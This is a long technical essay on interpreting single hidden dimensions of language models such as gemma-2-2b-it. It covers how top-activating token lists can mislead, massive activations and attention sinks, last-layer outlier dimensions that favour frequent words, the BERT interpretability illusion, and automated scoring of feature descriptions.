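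The opening may also have inflated the class shares for dimension 334. In every biology question, the word "biology" in the first sentence has a value of 147.3, close to the highest in the question. With 50 questions, it could fill half of the top 100. Roh and colleagues note that "chemistry" is the most frequent token at the highest values in the chemistry questions, which suggests that they count repeated tokens separately. But they can't have counted every repeat, because the first word, "The", ranks above "biology" in every question. It would have filled the other half of the list, so biology terms could not have made up 84%.

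It would be safer to remove the shared opening before ranking, or to count each distinct token only once. If the top 100 tokens for dimension 334 were still mostly biology terms, the dimension would be responding to the topic and not just to the name of the subject.

### Below the top of the list

The top 100 tokens are a small part of the text. If each of 50 biology questions had 15 biology terms, as the lipids question does, there would be 750 terms, and the 73 in the top 100 for dimension 2106 would be just under 10% of them. The rest could have any value below the cutoff.

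Cunningham and colleagues give an example of how much this can hide. Working mainly with small Pythia models, they looked for the hidden dimension that best represents an apostrophe. They ran a short sentence containing "don't" through the model and checked which dimensions had the highest and lowest values on the apostrophe. The two highest were outlier dimensions, and the best candidate was dimension 21, whose value was among the most negative.

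Cunningham and colleagues then counted the tokens at each of the dimension's activation levels. Apostrophes made up a large fraction of the tokens in the upper range but a very small fraction in the middle and lower ranges. They call the dimension polysemantic because it represents different information at different activation levels. Someone who looked only at the top tokens could easily have mistaken it for an apostrophe detector.

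For comparison, they used a feature from a sparse autoencoder. Most of the tokens that activate this feature are apostrophes, and those with lower activations are largely other punctuation marks. The comparison somewhat favors the feature, because a learned feature is zero unless its input passes a threshold, which excludes most unrelated tokens, while a hidden dimension has some value on every token, so its middle range will always contain a mixture.

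The weights of the learned feature, which is a weighted combination of hidden dimensions, are harder to dismiss. Dimension 21 had only the tenth-largest weight, and the nine dimensions with larger weights did not have apostrophes among their top tokens. Information about apostrophes was therefore spread over many dimensions, as expected from the rotation argument, and was easiest to see in dimension 21.

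Sometimes the clearest examples of a concept aren't at the top at all. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, studied coordinates of the hidden vectors in Llama-3.2-3B, using news articles from four categories. They associate coordinate 2587 with business news and show three example texts from each part of its range for that category:

- Near the average are ordinary business stories, such as one about a rise in a drinks company's earnings.
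- Near the upper boundary are stories that mix business with technology, such as one about Oracle's database sales.
- Near the lower boundary are stories with a hint of sport or world news, such as one about the fashion company Coach joining a stock index.

An investigator who read only the examples with the highest values might conclude that the coordinate responds to technology companies. Three texts per range are too few to establish the pattern, and there is no sign that anyone classified them without knowing their range. But the example shows why it helps to sample from the middle too.

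Haider and colleagues suggest that each concept has its own characteristic range of values within a coordinate. For a given category, the values of most coordinates are close to a normal distribution, with average kurtosis between about 3.2 and 4.0, and the categories often have different means. This supports their suggestion less than it seems to, because a coordinate that adds up small contributions from many unrelated features would also have roughly normal values, and its mean would shift between categories whenever some of those features were more common in one than in another.

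One could divide all the tokens into bands by their value on dimension 2106 and compute the share of biology terms in each band. If the dimension tracked biology over its whole range, the share would be well above the base rate of 20% in the upper bands and below it in the lower ones. If it were more like dimension 21, the share would drop to about 20% soon after the top band. Roh and colleagues break their counts down by activation range, but only within the top 100.

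### Measuring coherence with a number

Reading tokens by hand is slow, and a person who expects to find a theme will often find one. *TopK Language Models* proposes a measure called semantic entropy, which requires no human judgement. For a given dimension at a given layer, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Average the dimension's activation for each token in the vocabulary.
2. Keep the tokens whose average exceeds a threshold, set at 70% of the 99.9th percentile of the averages.
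3. Compute the cosine similarity between the embeddings of every pair of these tokens. It is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.
4. Sort the similarities into 1,000 bins, weighting each pair by the product of the two tokens' frequencies.
5. Compute the entropy of the resulting distribution, where q_b is the share of the total weight in bin b:

```
semantic entropy = − Σ_b q_b · log₂ q_b
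```

The score is 0 if all the weight is in one bin and about 10 if it is spread evenly over all 1,000. In ordinary 24-layer transformers, the average score was between 4.3 and 4.4 at nearly every layer. In TopK models, which keep only the 64 largest entries of the hidden vector in most layers and set the rest to zero, it was between 3.0 and 3.7. The paper used low scores to choose dimensions for closer study and then named them from their top tokens. One of them, dimension 894, responds to the word "work".

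A low score does not necessarily mean that the tokens are related, however, because the formula measures how much the similarities vary and not how high they are. Here is an invented example with three equally common tokens, leaving out the similarity of each token with itself:

| Similarities of the three pairs | Average similarity | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
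| 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.90, 0.70, 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.58 |

The second set consists of unrelated tokens and gets the same perfect score as the first. The third set is fairly coherent and gets the worst score.

The score also depends on the number of tokens. Five tokens form only ten pairs, so their entropy cannot exceed log₂ 10, or about 3.3. If the dimensions of TopK models tend to have fewer tokens above the threshold, their scores would be lower for that reason alone. The frequency weights can also let very common tokens dominate the score. As written, the formula pairs each token with itself, so if a dimension responds to "the" and a dozen unrelated rare words, nearly all the weight would fall in the bin for a similarity of 1, and the score would be close to 0.

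The average similarity between tokens would be a more direct measure. For dimension 2106, one could compare the average similarity between the distinct tokens in its top 100 with the average for equally common tokens drawn at random from the same questions. This would probably work better for dimension 2106 than for 1645. Tokens from 2106 such as "ATP" and "phosphorylation" occur in similar texts and are likely to have similar embeddings, but those from 1645, such as "Answer", "must" and a closing bracket, have little in common except their role in an exam question.

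## Extreme dimensions whose role is not a topic

Some dimensions are extreme because of where a token stands in the text, and others because of the word the model is about to predict. A list of top-activating tokens reveals neither role. Such dimensions are also among the largest, so a ranking by size will put them near the top. Researchers have studied two kinds closely:

| | Massive activations | Last-layer outlier dimensions |
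|---|---|---|
| Tokens | The first token, sometimes full stops and line breaks | Most tokens |
| Layers | From an early layer until shortly before the end | Mainly the last |
| Dimensions per model | A handful | 4 to 38 in eight models |
| Role | Help attention heads fall back on a fixed token | In most models, raise the scores of frequent words |

### Recognising massive activations

Owen and colleagues, following earlier work, define a model as having massive activations if the largest magnitude in its hidden states exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median magnitude. Small models show the same pattern at lower values, so McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, drop the thresholds. They find the layer with the highest ratio of largest to median magnitude and take the dimension with the largest magnitude there.

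Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, followed these values through Llama and Qwen models. Llama 2 7B has 64 blocks, counting attention and MLP blocks separately. The fourth block adds the extreme values, and they stay almost constant until the 62nd block cancels them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. The blocks in between typically add 100 to 1,000 times less to these dimensions. A layer-by-layer plot of one of these dimensions on the first token should therefore show a sudden rise, a long plateau and a sudden fall.

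Which word comes first hardly affects these activations. When Sun and colleagues put each vocabulary item in first position, between 98.4% and 99.9% of the items produced massive activations, depending on the model. Most of the exceptions were rare characters from scripts with little training text. Vocabulary items rarely produced massive activations later in a text. A list of top tokens for one of these dimensions would therefore contain whatever words the texts began with, and someone looking for a theme might well see one that the dimension doesn't represent.

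The index of an extreme dimension is also arbitrary. McClendon and colleagues compared three copies of Pythia-410m that differed only in their random seed. The three largest dimensions were 357, 130 and 966 in one copy, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. Within a run, the largest dimensions are settled early, by about training step 4,000 of 143,000 in one of these copies.

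### How an MLP block produces them

Three papers from 2026 agree that the extreme values come mainly from the MLP block of an early layer, but not on what sets it off. The models they study use a gated MLP block:

```
output = W_out · [ g(W_gate · x) × (W_in · x) ]
```

Here x is the token's normalised vector, and the multiplication sign means multiplying entry by entry. The function g is SiLU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and moves large negative ones close to zero. Both factors depend on x, so tripling the relevant part of x can make the output nine times as large.

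Sun and colleagues assume that g changes its inputs very little on the tokens in question. The value the block writes to a dimension k then becomes a sum of products of pairs of entries of x. For the extreme dimensions, one direction s dominates this sum:

```
output_k ≈ λ_k · (s · x)²
```

The constant λ_k is very large for a few dimensions, and s is nearly the same for all of them, so a token whose vector points along s triggers them all at once, in nearly fixed proportions. The first token triggers them because it can attend only to itself. The early attention blocks therefore apply the same linear transformation to it in every text, and this transformation moves its vector towards s.

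*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption about g in six models and found it approximately true only in Llama-2-7B. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the cosine similarity between g's inputs and outputs was 0.23.

The effect was instead traced to a single entry of x, which is entry 894 in Llama-3.2-1B. On the first token of a random sequence, this entry had a value of 8.8, while every other entry was below 2 in magnitude. Swapping the largest value of a random input vector into entry 894 made the MLP block produce massive activations, but swapping it into entry 0 or entry 1742 did not.

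The weights suggest why a few dimensions become extreme. As one entry of x grows, the block's output approaches the square of that entry times a fixed mixture of W_out's columns. For entry 894, a single column has 99.98% of the squared weight in the mixture, and this column is concentrated on those few dimensions. Mao and colleagues found a triggering entry in all six models, though its index varies and in three models it has to be strongly negative.

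These two explanations can be reconciled. In both, the output grows with the square of something in x, and if s lies mostly along one axis, "the direction s" and "entry 894" are nearly the same thing. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason for one entry to stand out. In layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, the normalisation before the MLP block enlarges the first token far more than the others, because that token's large values coincide with large gains. The paper concludes that the gains and the MLP weights produce the massive activations together, with the MLP block contributing most of the effect.

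They also say the values emerge in a single layer. Sun and colleagues report two layers in Qwen2.5 7B, the fourth and fifth, so "one or two" is probably more accurate.

One of Mao and colleagues' experiments casts some doubt on the importance of the single entry. They overwrote entry 894 on the first token and measured how much attention that token received in the next layer. The share was 89% with the original value of 8.8 and stayed near that level for every replacement down to −2.5. It fell to 46% only below about −7.5. Setting the entry to zero therefore made almost no difference. Either the other entries can produce massive activations without it, or the attention pattern doesn't depend on those activations. The paper illustrates the extreme values at settings of +25 and −25, so we can't tell from the illustration which explanation is right.

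Still, entry 894 is a hidden dimension, and a strongly negative value there predictably switches something off, so it is a better example of a single dimension with a definite function than the much larger dimensions it helps trigger.

### What massive activations do

An attention head gives each token a set of weights over itself and the tokens before it, and the softmax function makes these weights sum to 1. The head therefore has to put weight somewhere even when no earlier token is useful. In such cases, many heads put most of the weight on the first token, a pattern known as an attention sink.

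Normalisation makes a token with a massive activation an easy target for an attention head that has nothing better to attend to. Suppose the first token's vector has one entry of 2,000 and 2,303 entries of size 1. Its root mean square is about 42, so after normalisation the large entry is 48 and the others are 0.024. Almost nothing remains of the word that produced the small entries. In Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues found that the vectors of different tokens with massive activations became nearly identical in direction. The head can therefore learn to match one constant vector.

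This probably explains why Kaul and colleagues still found outliers with the standard softmax after removing Adam's dependence on the axes. Their modified softmax lets the attention weights sum to less than 1, so a head doesn't need a sink.

Shi and colleagues regard attention sinks as a consequence of massive activations. Sun and colleagues disagree, and their evidence is stronger because they trained models in which the two do not vary together. Each row below describes a Llama-style model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. The sink ratio measures how common attention sinks are.

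| Training set-up | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Normalising each block's output as well as its input | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| Squashing each entry separately instead of normalising | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |
| Standard, without weight decay | 12,275 | 33.8% | 10.4 |

Attention sinks remain common when the extreme values mostly disappear, and they become rarer when those values triple. Shi and colleagues observe a sink in the layer where massive activations first emerge, even though that layer's attention block runs before its MLP block. Massive activations may still help form sinks in existing models, but a model can evidently form sinks in other ways.

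The last row also shows how much the size of these values depends on training settings. Weight decay shrinks all weights slightly at every training step. McClendon and colleagues varied its strength in a small model and found that the peak size of the largest activation was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of that strength.

They also examine a possible benefit during training. The first token receives gradients from all the later tokens that attend to it, and normalisation divides those gradients by the token's root mean square, so a large vector keeps the gradient small. Removing the largest dimension changed the root mean square by only about 5%, and the gradient changed in proportion. The benefit therefore depends on the token's overall size, to which several dimensions contribute, rather than on any single dimension.

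These findings apply to models with ordinary attention. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier work had hardly examined models that replace some of their attention layers with linear attention, which takes less compute.

### Dimension 334 on the opening marker

In gemma-2-2b-it, dimension 334 averages about 2,044 across layers on the marker that opens every text. Owen and colleagues found massive activations in the base version of this model, and dimension 334 is almost certainly one of the dimensions where they occur. Dimension 535, at 932 on the marker, is probably another. Because the marker comes first, each dimension's value there is the same for every text and can't indicate the topic.

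"The", which follows the marker in the questions from Roh and colleagues, is harder to classify. Its value of about 326 on dimension 334 looks like a weaker massive activation. But if the extreme dimensions rose together in fixed proportions, as they do in Llama and Qwen, dimension 535 should be between 100 and 150 on this word, and its highest value after the marker is only 15.2. The word's position may matter more than its identity, because "The" occurs twice more in the answer options of the lipids question, and its value on dimension 334 stays below 116 there.

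The marker's value is surprisingly large for this architecture, since Gemma-2 normalises each block's output, and that change reduced the largest activation to 520 in the training experiment above. After normalisation and before the gain, no entry of a block's output can exceed √2304, or 48. Even if every gain were 1 and all 52 blocks put their entire output into dimension 334, the average across layers would be only about 1,300. The dimension must therefore have a large gain in at least one block, or start from a large entry in the marker's embedding. Anyone with the model's weights could quickly check both.

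The earlier ablation of massive activations in Gemma-2-2B suggests that the model depends on the marker's value regardless of the text's topic. Damage from masking dimension 334 is therefore weak evidence that the dimension tracks topics.

Its topic readings come from other tokens, and the listed words have values between about 115 and 150. Massive activations don't explain the differences between these values or their high baseline. A dimension that stays near 100 on ordinary words looks more like an outlier dimension.

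### Outlier dimensions in the last layer

In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) looked for dimensions that are extreme on most inputs. They gave eight models 50,000 Wikipedia passages of 100 words and recorded the last-layer vector from which each model predicts the next token. They ranked the absolute values of all dimensions on all passages and called the top 1% extreme. They defined an outlier dimension as one whose median value over the passages is extreme.

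Using the median excludes massive activations. If the cutoff were 10, a dimension with values 12, 11, 14, 2 and 13 on five passages would qualify, because its median is 12. A dimension with values 2,000, 1, 1, 1 and 1 would not, although its average is far higher.

The models had between 4 and 38 such dimensions, out of several thousand. Most of these were not outliers in earlier layers, so an average over all layers could hide them. Macocco and colleagues then set the outlier dimensions to zero in the last layer:

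| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Distinct predicted tokens before | Distinct predicted tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pythia-12b | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| mistral-7b | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 6,334 | 7,098 |
| llama-8b | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| olmo2-13b | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 8,317 | 13,320 |
| qwen-14b | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
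| stable-12b | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 8,029 | 1,821 |
| opt-13b | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| gemma-9b | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 8,229 | 8,539 |

Zeroing the same number of random dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. This comparison is a little unfair because random dimensions have much smaller values, so zeroing them is a milder change. The number of distinct predictions is better evidence of what the outlier dimensions do. General damage could raise or lower this number, but zeroing the outlier dimensions raised it by hundreds or thousands in pythia-12b and most of the other models.

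The reverse experiment supports the same interpretation. With only its 36 outlier dimensions left, pythia-12b predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages and "a" for another 5,015. It predicted only 195 different tokens in total and was right 4.7% of the time. With 36 random dimensions instead, accuracy was below 0.1%. Since "the" or "a" is the correct answer for 7.5% of the passages, a model that ignores the text can still get some right by guessing common words.

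### Reading a dimension through the unembedding matrix

The unembedding matrix U shows how a last-layer dimension can favour some words over others. It has one entry for each pair of word and dimension, and the score of a word w is

```
score(w) = Σ_j U(w, j) · x_j

x_j = value of dimension j in the last layer, after the final normalisation
```

Dimension j contributes U(w, j) · x_j to the score of word w, so one can read the dimension by sorting the vocabulary by U(w, j) and looking at the words at both ends. A negative x_j raises the scores of words with negative entries. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so it helps to subtract the average of U(w, j) over the vocabulary first.

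Macocco and colleagues correlated these entries with how often each word occurs. The correlation was usually near zero for ordinary dimensions but clearly positive or negative for many outlier dimensions.

In an invented example, an outlier dimension has the value 30 on every text. Its entry in U is 0.15 for "the" and 0.02 for two rarer words, "States" and "glacier". The other dimensions vary with the text:

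| Text | Word | From the outlier dimension | From all other dimensions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One that ends in "United" | States | 0.6 | 9 | 9.6 |
| One that ends in "United" | the | 4.5 | 2 | 6.5 |
| One with many possible endings | glacier | 0.6 | 4 | 4.6 |
| One with many possible endings | the | 4.5 | 3 | 7.5 |

The model predicts "States" for one text and "the" for the other. Without the outlier dimension, it still predicts "States" for the first text, but in the second "glacier" now scores higher than "the", by 4 to 3. Removing the dimension therefore changes the prediction only where the evidence is weak, and there it replaces a common word with a rarer one, which is usually a worse guess.

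In pythia-12b, the 36 outlier dimensions together add about 5 to the score of "the" when the model predicts "the". They add about as much to the score of "the" when the model predicts "States", so the other 5,084 dimensions have to outweigh them. Macocco and colleagues conclude that outlier dimensions act like a constant term that favours frequent words. Listing the input tokens with the highest values on one of these dimensions would mostly sort small fluctuations around a large constant.

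Much of this constant comes from fixed weights. In pythia-12b, 20 of the 39 unusually large biases in the final normalisation fall on outlier dimensions, which make up less than 1% of all dimensions. The model favoured common words before it developed the dimensions that now carry this preference. At step 500 of training, it already predicted words such as "the" and "of" too often, but it had only one outlier dimension, which was not among the 36 in the final model. Outlier dimensions appeared in larger numbers around steps 3,000 to 4,000.

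Three of the eight models don't fit this pattern. Without its outlier dimensions, stable-12b loses a lot of accuracy but predicts fewer distinct tokens. In opt-13b and gemma-9b, removing the outliers has little effect, and the outliers' contributions to the score of the words they favour add up to almost zero. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the outliers in these two models may act more like massive activations, but they leave the question open.

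According to their list of model details, only opt-13b and gemma-9b of the eight models use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. With a shared matrix, an entry that raises a word's score also goes into that word's starting vector, so reserving a few dimensions for word frequency might have drawbacks. Two models are too few to establish that sharing has this effect. But gemma-2-2b-it, a smaller model in the same family as gemma-9b, also shares its matrix, so it would be unwise to assume that dimension 334's high level favours frequent words. Correlating its entries in U with word frequency would be a quick test.

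### How dimension 275 came to encode uncertainty

One training run of a GPT-2-scale model shows how a dimension can acquire this kind of role. The model had 768 hidden dimensions and 11 layers. Its embeddings started random, while the unembedding matrix and each block's output weights started at zero.

By chance, "the" started with a value of −3.72 on dimension 275, the most extreme of its 768 entries. Because "the" made up 3.4% of the training text, this one value lowered the dimension's average over the text by 0.125. The average came to −0.22, among the most lopsided of all the dimensions. Training then amplified the imbalance:

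1. At the first step, only the unembedding matrix could learn. Whenever a word followed "the", training moved that word's entries in U towards the vector for "the" and moved the other words' entries away from it. About 9,000 of the 50,000 words ended up with a lower entry for dimension 275. They tended to be common words, since words that often follow "the" are usually common in general.
2. At the second step, the MLP neurons began to learn. They could improve predictions by moving each token's vector towards the entries of the words likely to come next. Common words now had negative entries for dimension 275, so the neurons on average pushed the dimension down. It fell on 98% of tokens.
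3. The dimension was now negative after almost every word, where at first it had been strongly negative mainly on "the". The next update to U therefore lowered the entries of words that are common after *any* word, which gave the neurons more reason to push the dimension down, and so on.

Results from a much smaller model suggest why the imbalance mattered. The model had two dimensions and was trained to predict digits that occurred with different frequencies. With ordinary random starting values, it encoded those frequencies across both dimensions. When one dimension started at 10 for every digit, the model encoded them in that dimension alone. That dimension had larger gradients, which did not cancel because its values all had the same sign. The model was trained with plain SGD, so a special axis can arise without the optimizer effect described earlier, although here the starting value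 was very large and set by hand.

After 600 steps, dimension 275 had a clear effect on the output. If the final vector kept its length but pointed entirely in this dimension's negative direction, the model would predict each word at roughly its overall frequency in the training text. That is a sensible prediction when the context doesn't indicate what comes next. Strongly negative values therefore correspond to uncertainty, and an MLP neuron that responds to a specific fact can raise the dimension to make the prediction more confident. The dimension acts as a substitute for a separate bias for each word, which this model's unembedding lacked.

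Dimension 275 shares this role with dimensions 360 and 573. The vector that best reproduces the word frequencies has about half of its magnitude in the negative direction of dimension 275, a quarter in the negative direction of 360, and a quarter in the positive direction of 573. Its prediction loss against those frequencies is 7.73, compared with 7.66 for a perfect match and 10.8 for equal probabilities across all words. The unit that plays this role is therefore most accurately called a direction, although an unusually simple one that lies mostly along three axes.

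The three dimensions also differ in the words they give weight to. Compared with dimension 275, dimension 360 gives more weight to capitalised words without a space before them, as at the start of a document, and dimension 573 gives more to fragments that continue a word. Sorting the vocabulary by the difference between two dimensions' entries in U shows this. A list of input tokens would be of little use because dimension 275 is negative on nearly all of them.

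## Checking a reading against other texts and random directions

Dimension 2106 of gemma-2-2b-it looks like a detector of biology terms when one reads its top tokens in biology exam questions. Comparing these tokens with the dimension's top tokens in a different kind of text, and with the top tokens of random directions, would show how far to trust that reading. Roh and colleagues compared several subjects, but all their texts were exam questions, and they did not report top tokens for random directions. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) made both comparisons on an older model in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, with discouraging results.

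### The BERT illusion

BERT puts a marker in front of each text. Researchers often use the marker's final-layer vector, which has 768 entries, as a summary of the sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues call these entries neurons, but the entries are hidden dimensions because they come from the final hidden state, not from inside an MLP block.

They computed this vector for 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from the website Quora, two sets of text from Wikipedia, and novels. They then sorted each collection by the value of a single coordinate. Coordinate 221 gave a clear pattern in three of the collections, but a different one each time:

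| Collection | Top sentences for coordinate 221 |
|---|---|
| Quora questions | Questions about the meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages | Historical events, in sentences that begin with a date |
| Novels | Characters taking something out of a briefcase, pocket or coat |

Any one of these lists would have supported a confident reading. To test how common this was, two annotators judged each of many sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top ten sentences for a randomly chosen coordinate, the top ten for a random direction, or ten random sentences. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from but not whether they were top sentences or random ones.

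| Sentences shown | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Sentences that fit the pattern, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a coordinate | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.8 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.9 |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.1 |

The annotators rarely agreed on a pattern in random sentences, so they were not simply imagining patterns. But they found patterns as often for random directions as for coordinates, so a coherent list of sentences is not evidence that a coordinate is special. The patterns also varied with the text, and each coordinate had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

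The samples are so small that the difference between 80% and 82% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so coordinates could have a real advantage of nearly 20 points that this experiment did not detect. The paper describes the 25 sets as 25 coordinates, but its counts for the separate collections also add up to 25, so the sets are probably 25 lists from fewer coordinates.

### Where the patterns come from

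Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes, and the first is that each collection of text covers only a small part of what people write. A simple classifier could use a sentence's vector to tell, with high accuracy, which of the four collections it came from. The top sentences from Quora and from the novels therefore come from different regions of the space, even when both are extreme along the same coordinate.

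The top sentences from different collections also often differ in activation strength. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the top ten activation values in each pair of collections, the two ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, every top sentence from one collection had a higher value than every top sentence from the other. Ranking all the sentences together would have shown that some of the patterns came from much weaker activations.

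The pattern appears because BERT places similar sentences close together. The sentences farthest out in any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours and share a topic. But the topic doesn't necessarily get steadily stronger along that direction, and the farthest sentences in another dataset may share a different topic.

To test this, they measured how similar the top sentences were to one another and to their nearest neighbours in the full space. If a top-ten list is just a local cluster, the two sets of similarities should look alike. On a scale where 1 means identical distributions, the overlap averaged 0.026 for lists with a pattern and 0.010 for lists without one. The difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0004), but both numbers are close to zero, so it is hard to tell how much of the illusion is due to local clusters.

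A few odd sentences also appeared in many of the top-ten lists. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 coordinates, and the most isolated 1% of the questions filled 48% of all top-ten places. But the illusion remained when Bolukbasi and colleagues left these sentences out.

The third cause is annotator error. The number of patterns reported per list ranged from 0.56 to 1.6 across annotators. A comparison is fair only if the same people judge both the candidate dimension and the controls, since a lenient annotator could otherwise make either look better.

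### What the illusion does not rule out

Some coordinates did track the same thing in all four collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences into five equal groups by activation and counted how often each of 915 words common to all four collections occurred in each group. They looked for counts that rose or fell steadily from the first group to the last. Five numbers can come in 120 orders, and only two rise or fall throughout, so chance would produce a steady trend 1.7% of the time.

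Within a single collection, between 23% and 30% of coordinate-word pairs had a steady trend. In all four collections, 1.9% did, or about 17 words per coordinate, compared with fewer than one pair in ten million expected by chance. The words that most often had such trends were quotation marks and common words such as "can", "is" and "she", so the trends shared across collections reflected grammar and style more than topics such as songs or battles. Bolukbasi and colleagues do not report this figure for random directions, which might have just as many shared trends.

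There are two reasons not to apply the illusion finding directly to dimension 2106. First, Bolukbasi and colleagues picked their coordinates at random, while Roh and colleagues selected theirs for size and for differences between subjects. If a dozen of BERT's 768 coordinates had a stable meaning, a random sample of 25 would contain fewer than one of them on average. Second, the BERT vectors summarise whole sentences, which have many properties that an annotator could notice, so they offer more chances to find an accidental pattern than a list of single tokens does.

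Selected dimensions still need a control. The apparent meanings of dimensions 1807 and 987 change with the subject of the questions, much as the apparent meaning of coordinate 221 changes with the collection. We also don't know what random directions in gemma-2-2b-it would look like if someone selected them in the same way.

### Scoring descriptions automatically

Human annotators can check a few dozen lists, but a model has thousands of dimensions. In their 2023 attempt to explain GPT-2's neurons with GPT-4, Bills and colleagues introduced an automated test called simulation. Cunningham and colleagues used this version of it:

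1. Record the unit's activation on every token of 50,000 short fragments of web text, and rescale the values to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. Take the 20 fragments with the highest activations. Show five of them to GPT-4, with the values, and ask for a description of what activates the unit.
3. Give the description to a second language model, GPT-3.5, along with ten new fragments. Five of these have high activations and five are random. Ask it to predict the value on every token.
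4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and actual values. This is the unit's score.

In an invented example, the text is "Cells make ATP from glucose" and the actual values for its five words are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 5. From the description "the molecule ATP", the second model predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.81, and it would be higher if the description also covered glucose. Real scores are usually lower. Among the first five learned features that Cunningham and colleagues list, "the number '5'" scored 0.57, legal terms scored 0.19 and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

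Each score is based on only 640 tokens. Including fragments with high activations raises the score, because a few large values are easy to predict, and scores from random fragments alone were much lower. Cunningham and colleagues mixed the two kinds of fragment because a random sample this small would often contain no strong activation.

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) replaced simulation with yes-or-no questions, which take less compute and so allow more test texts. In their detection test, a language model reads a description and five short texts and decides which texts activate the unit. In their fuzzing test, each text has some tokens marked, and the model decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the unit. They scored each unit on 100 texts that activate it (ten from each tenth of its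 activation range) and 100 that don't. Guessing gives a score of 0.5 on both tests.

The two tests can give different results. One feature's description was about verbs that connect a subject with further details in formal or descriptive writing. It scored 0.9 on fuzzing because the scorer could recognise a correctly marked "is", but only 0.43 on detection because nearly every English text contains such a verb.

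Paulo and colleagues also compared descriptions written only from the highest activations, like the one for dimension 2106, with descriptions written from examples across the whole range. Those based on the highest activations had slightly lower median scores (0.73 against 0.77 on fuzzing). For one feature, the top examples suggested the concept of a buffer. The wider sample also included "buff" and the television character Buffy, and the broader description raised the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93. For another feature, the top examples gave a good description about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89, while the wider sample gave a vague one about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54. It is therefore safer to write a description from each kind of sample and test both.

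These tests need a cutoff between active and inactive tokens. A hidden dimension has no natural cutoff, so an investigator has to choose one, for example by counting the top 1% of values as active.

### How the model's own coordinates compare

Cunningham and colleagues used simulation scores to compare several ways of choosing directions in the residual stream, mainly in Pythia-70m, a small model with 512 hidden dimensions. They scored 150 directions of each type:

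- the model's own coordinates;
- random directions;
- directions from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds those along which the vectors vary most;
- directions from independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for those whose values are statistically independent and far from a normal distribution;
- features learned by a sparse autoencoder.

The learned features did best in the early layers. ICA, the best of the other methods, matched them in layer 4, and in the final layer the learned features had almost no advantage. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues report that the model's own coordinates were no more interpretable than random directions. This agrees with the BERT result, although the model, texts and method of judging were all different.

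Learned features may be easier to describe than PCA or ICA directions because a learned feature is zero on most tokens, while a PCA or ICA direction is active on about half of them. To test this, Cunningham and colleagues repeated the comparison, allowing only a fixed number of PCA or ICA directions to be active on any token. This closed only a small part of the gap.

The comparison may also underrate coordinates, because Cunningham and colleagues replaced negative values with zeros and so scored only the positive half of each coordinate and each random direction. They would have missed the apostrophes at the negative end of dimension 21. A few exceptions would also barely change the average. If five of the 150 coordinates scored 0.5 and the rest scored 0.05, the average would be only 0.065. The result is good evidence that a typical coordinate has no special meaning, but a few coordinates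 could still have one.

The appendix also gives some evidence about how to find such exceptions. Among the learned features, the score had almost no correlation with a feature's variance (0.02) or mean (−0.09). It was somewhat higher for features with lopsided values (a correlation of 0.20 with skew). It also rose with the kurtosis of a feature's values across many tokens, though the table gives that correlation as 0.15 and the text as 0.24. If the same holds for hidden dimensions, ranking them by average size is a poor way to find readable ones, and looking for rare, one-sided activity would be slightly better.

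### High scores from random parts

An automated score needs a baseline too. Paulo and colleagues report these medians for Gemma 2 9b:

| What they scored | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Random descriptions | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Autoencoder with random weights | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| The model's neurons, counting only the 32 most active per token | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Trained autoencoder with 16,000 features | 0.73 | 0.70 |
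| Trained autoencoder with 131,000 features | 0.76 | 0.74 |

Here, random weights score little better than guessing. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller gap in Gemma-2-2B, the base version of the model Roh and colleagues studied. An autoencoder's encoder sets how active each feature is, and its decoder holds the direction each feature adds to the reconstruction. Korznikov and colleagues started every decoder direction at random and kept its cosine similarity with that starting direction at 0.8 or above. The features of this restricted autoencoder averaged 0.87 on a detection test, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary one.

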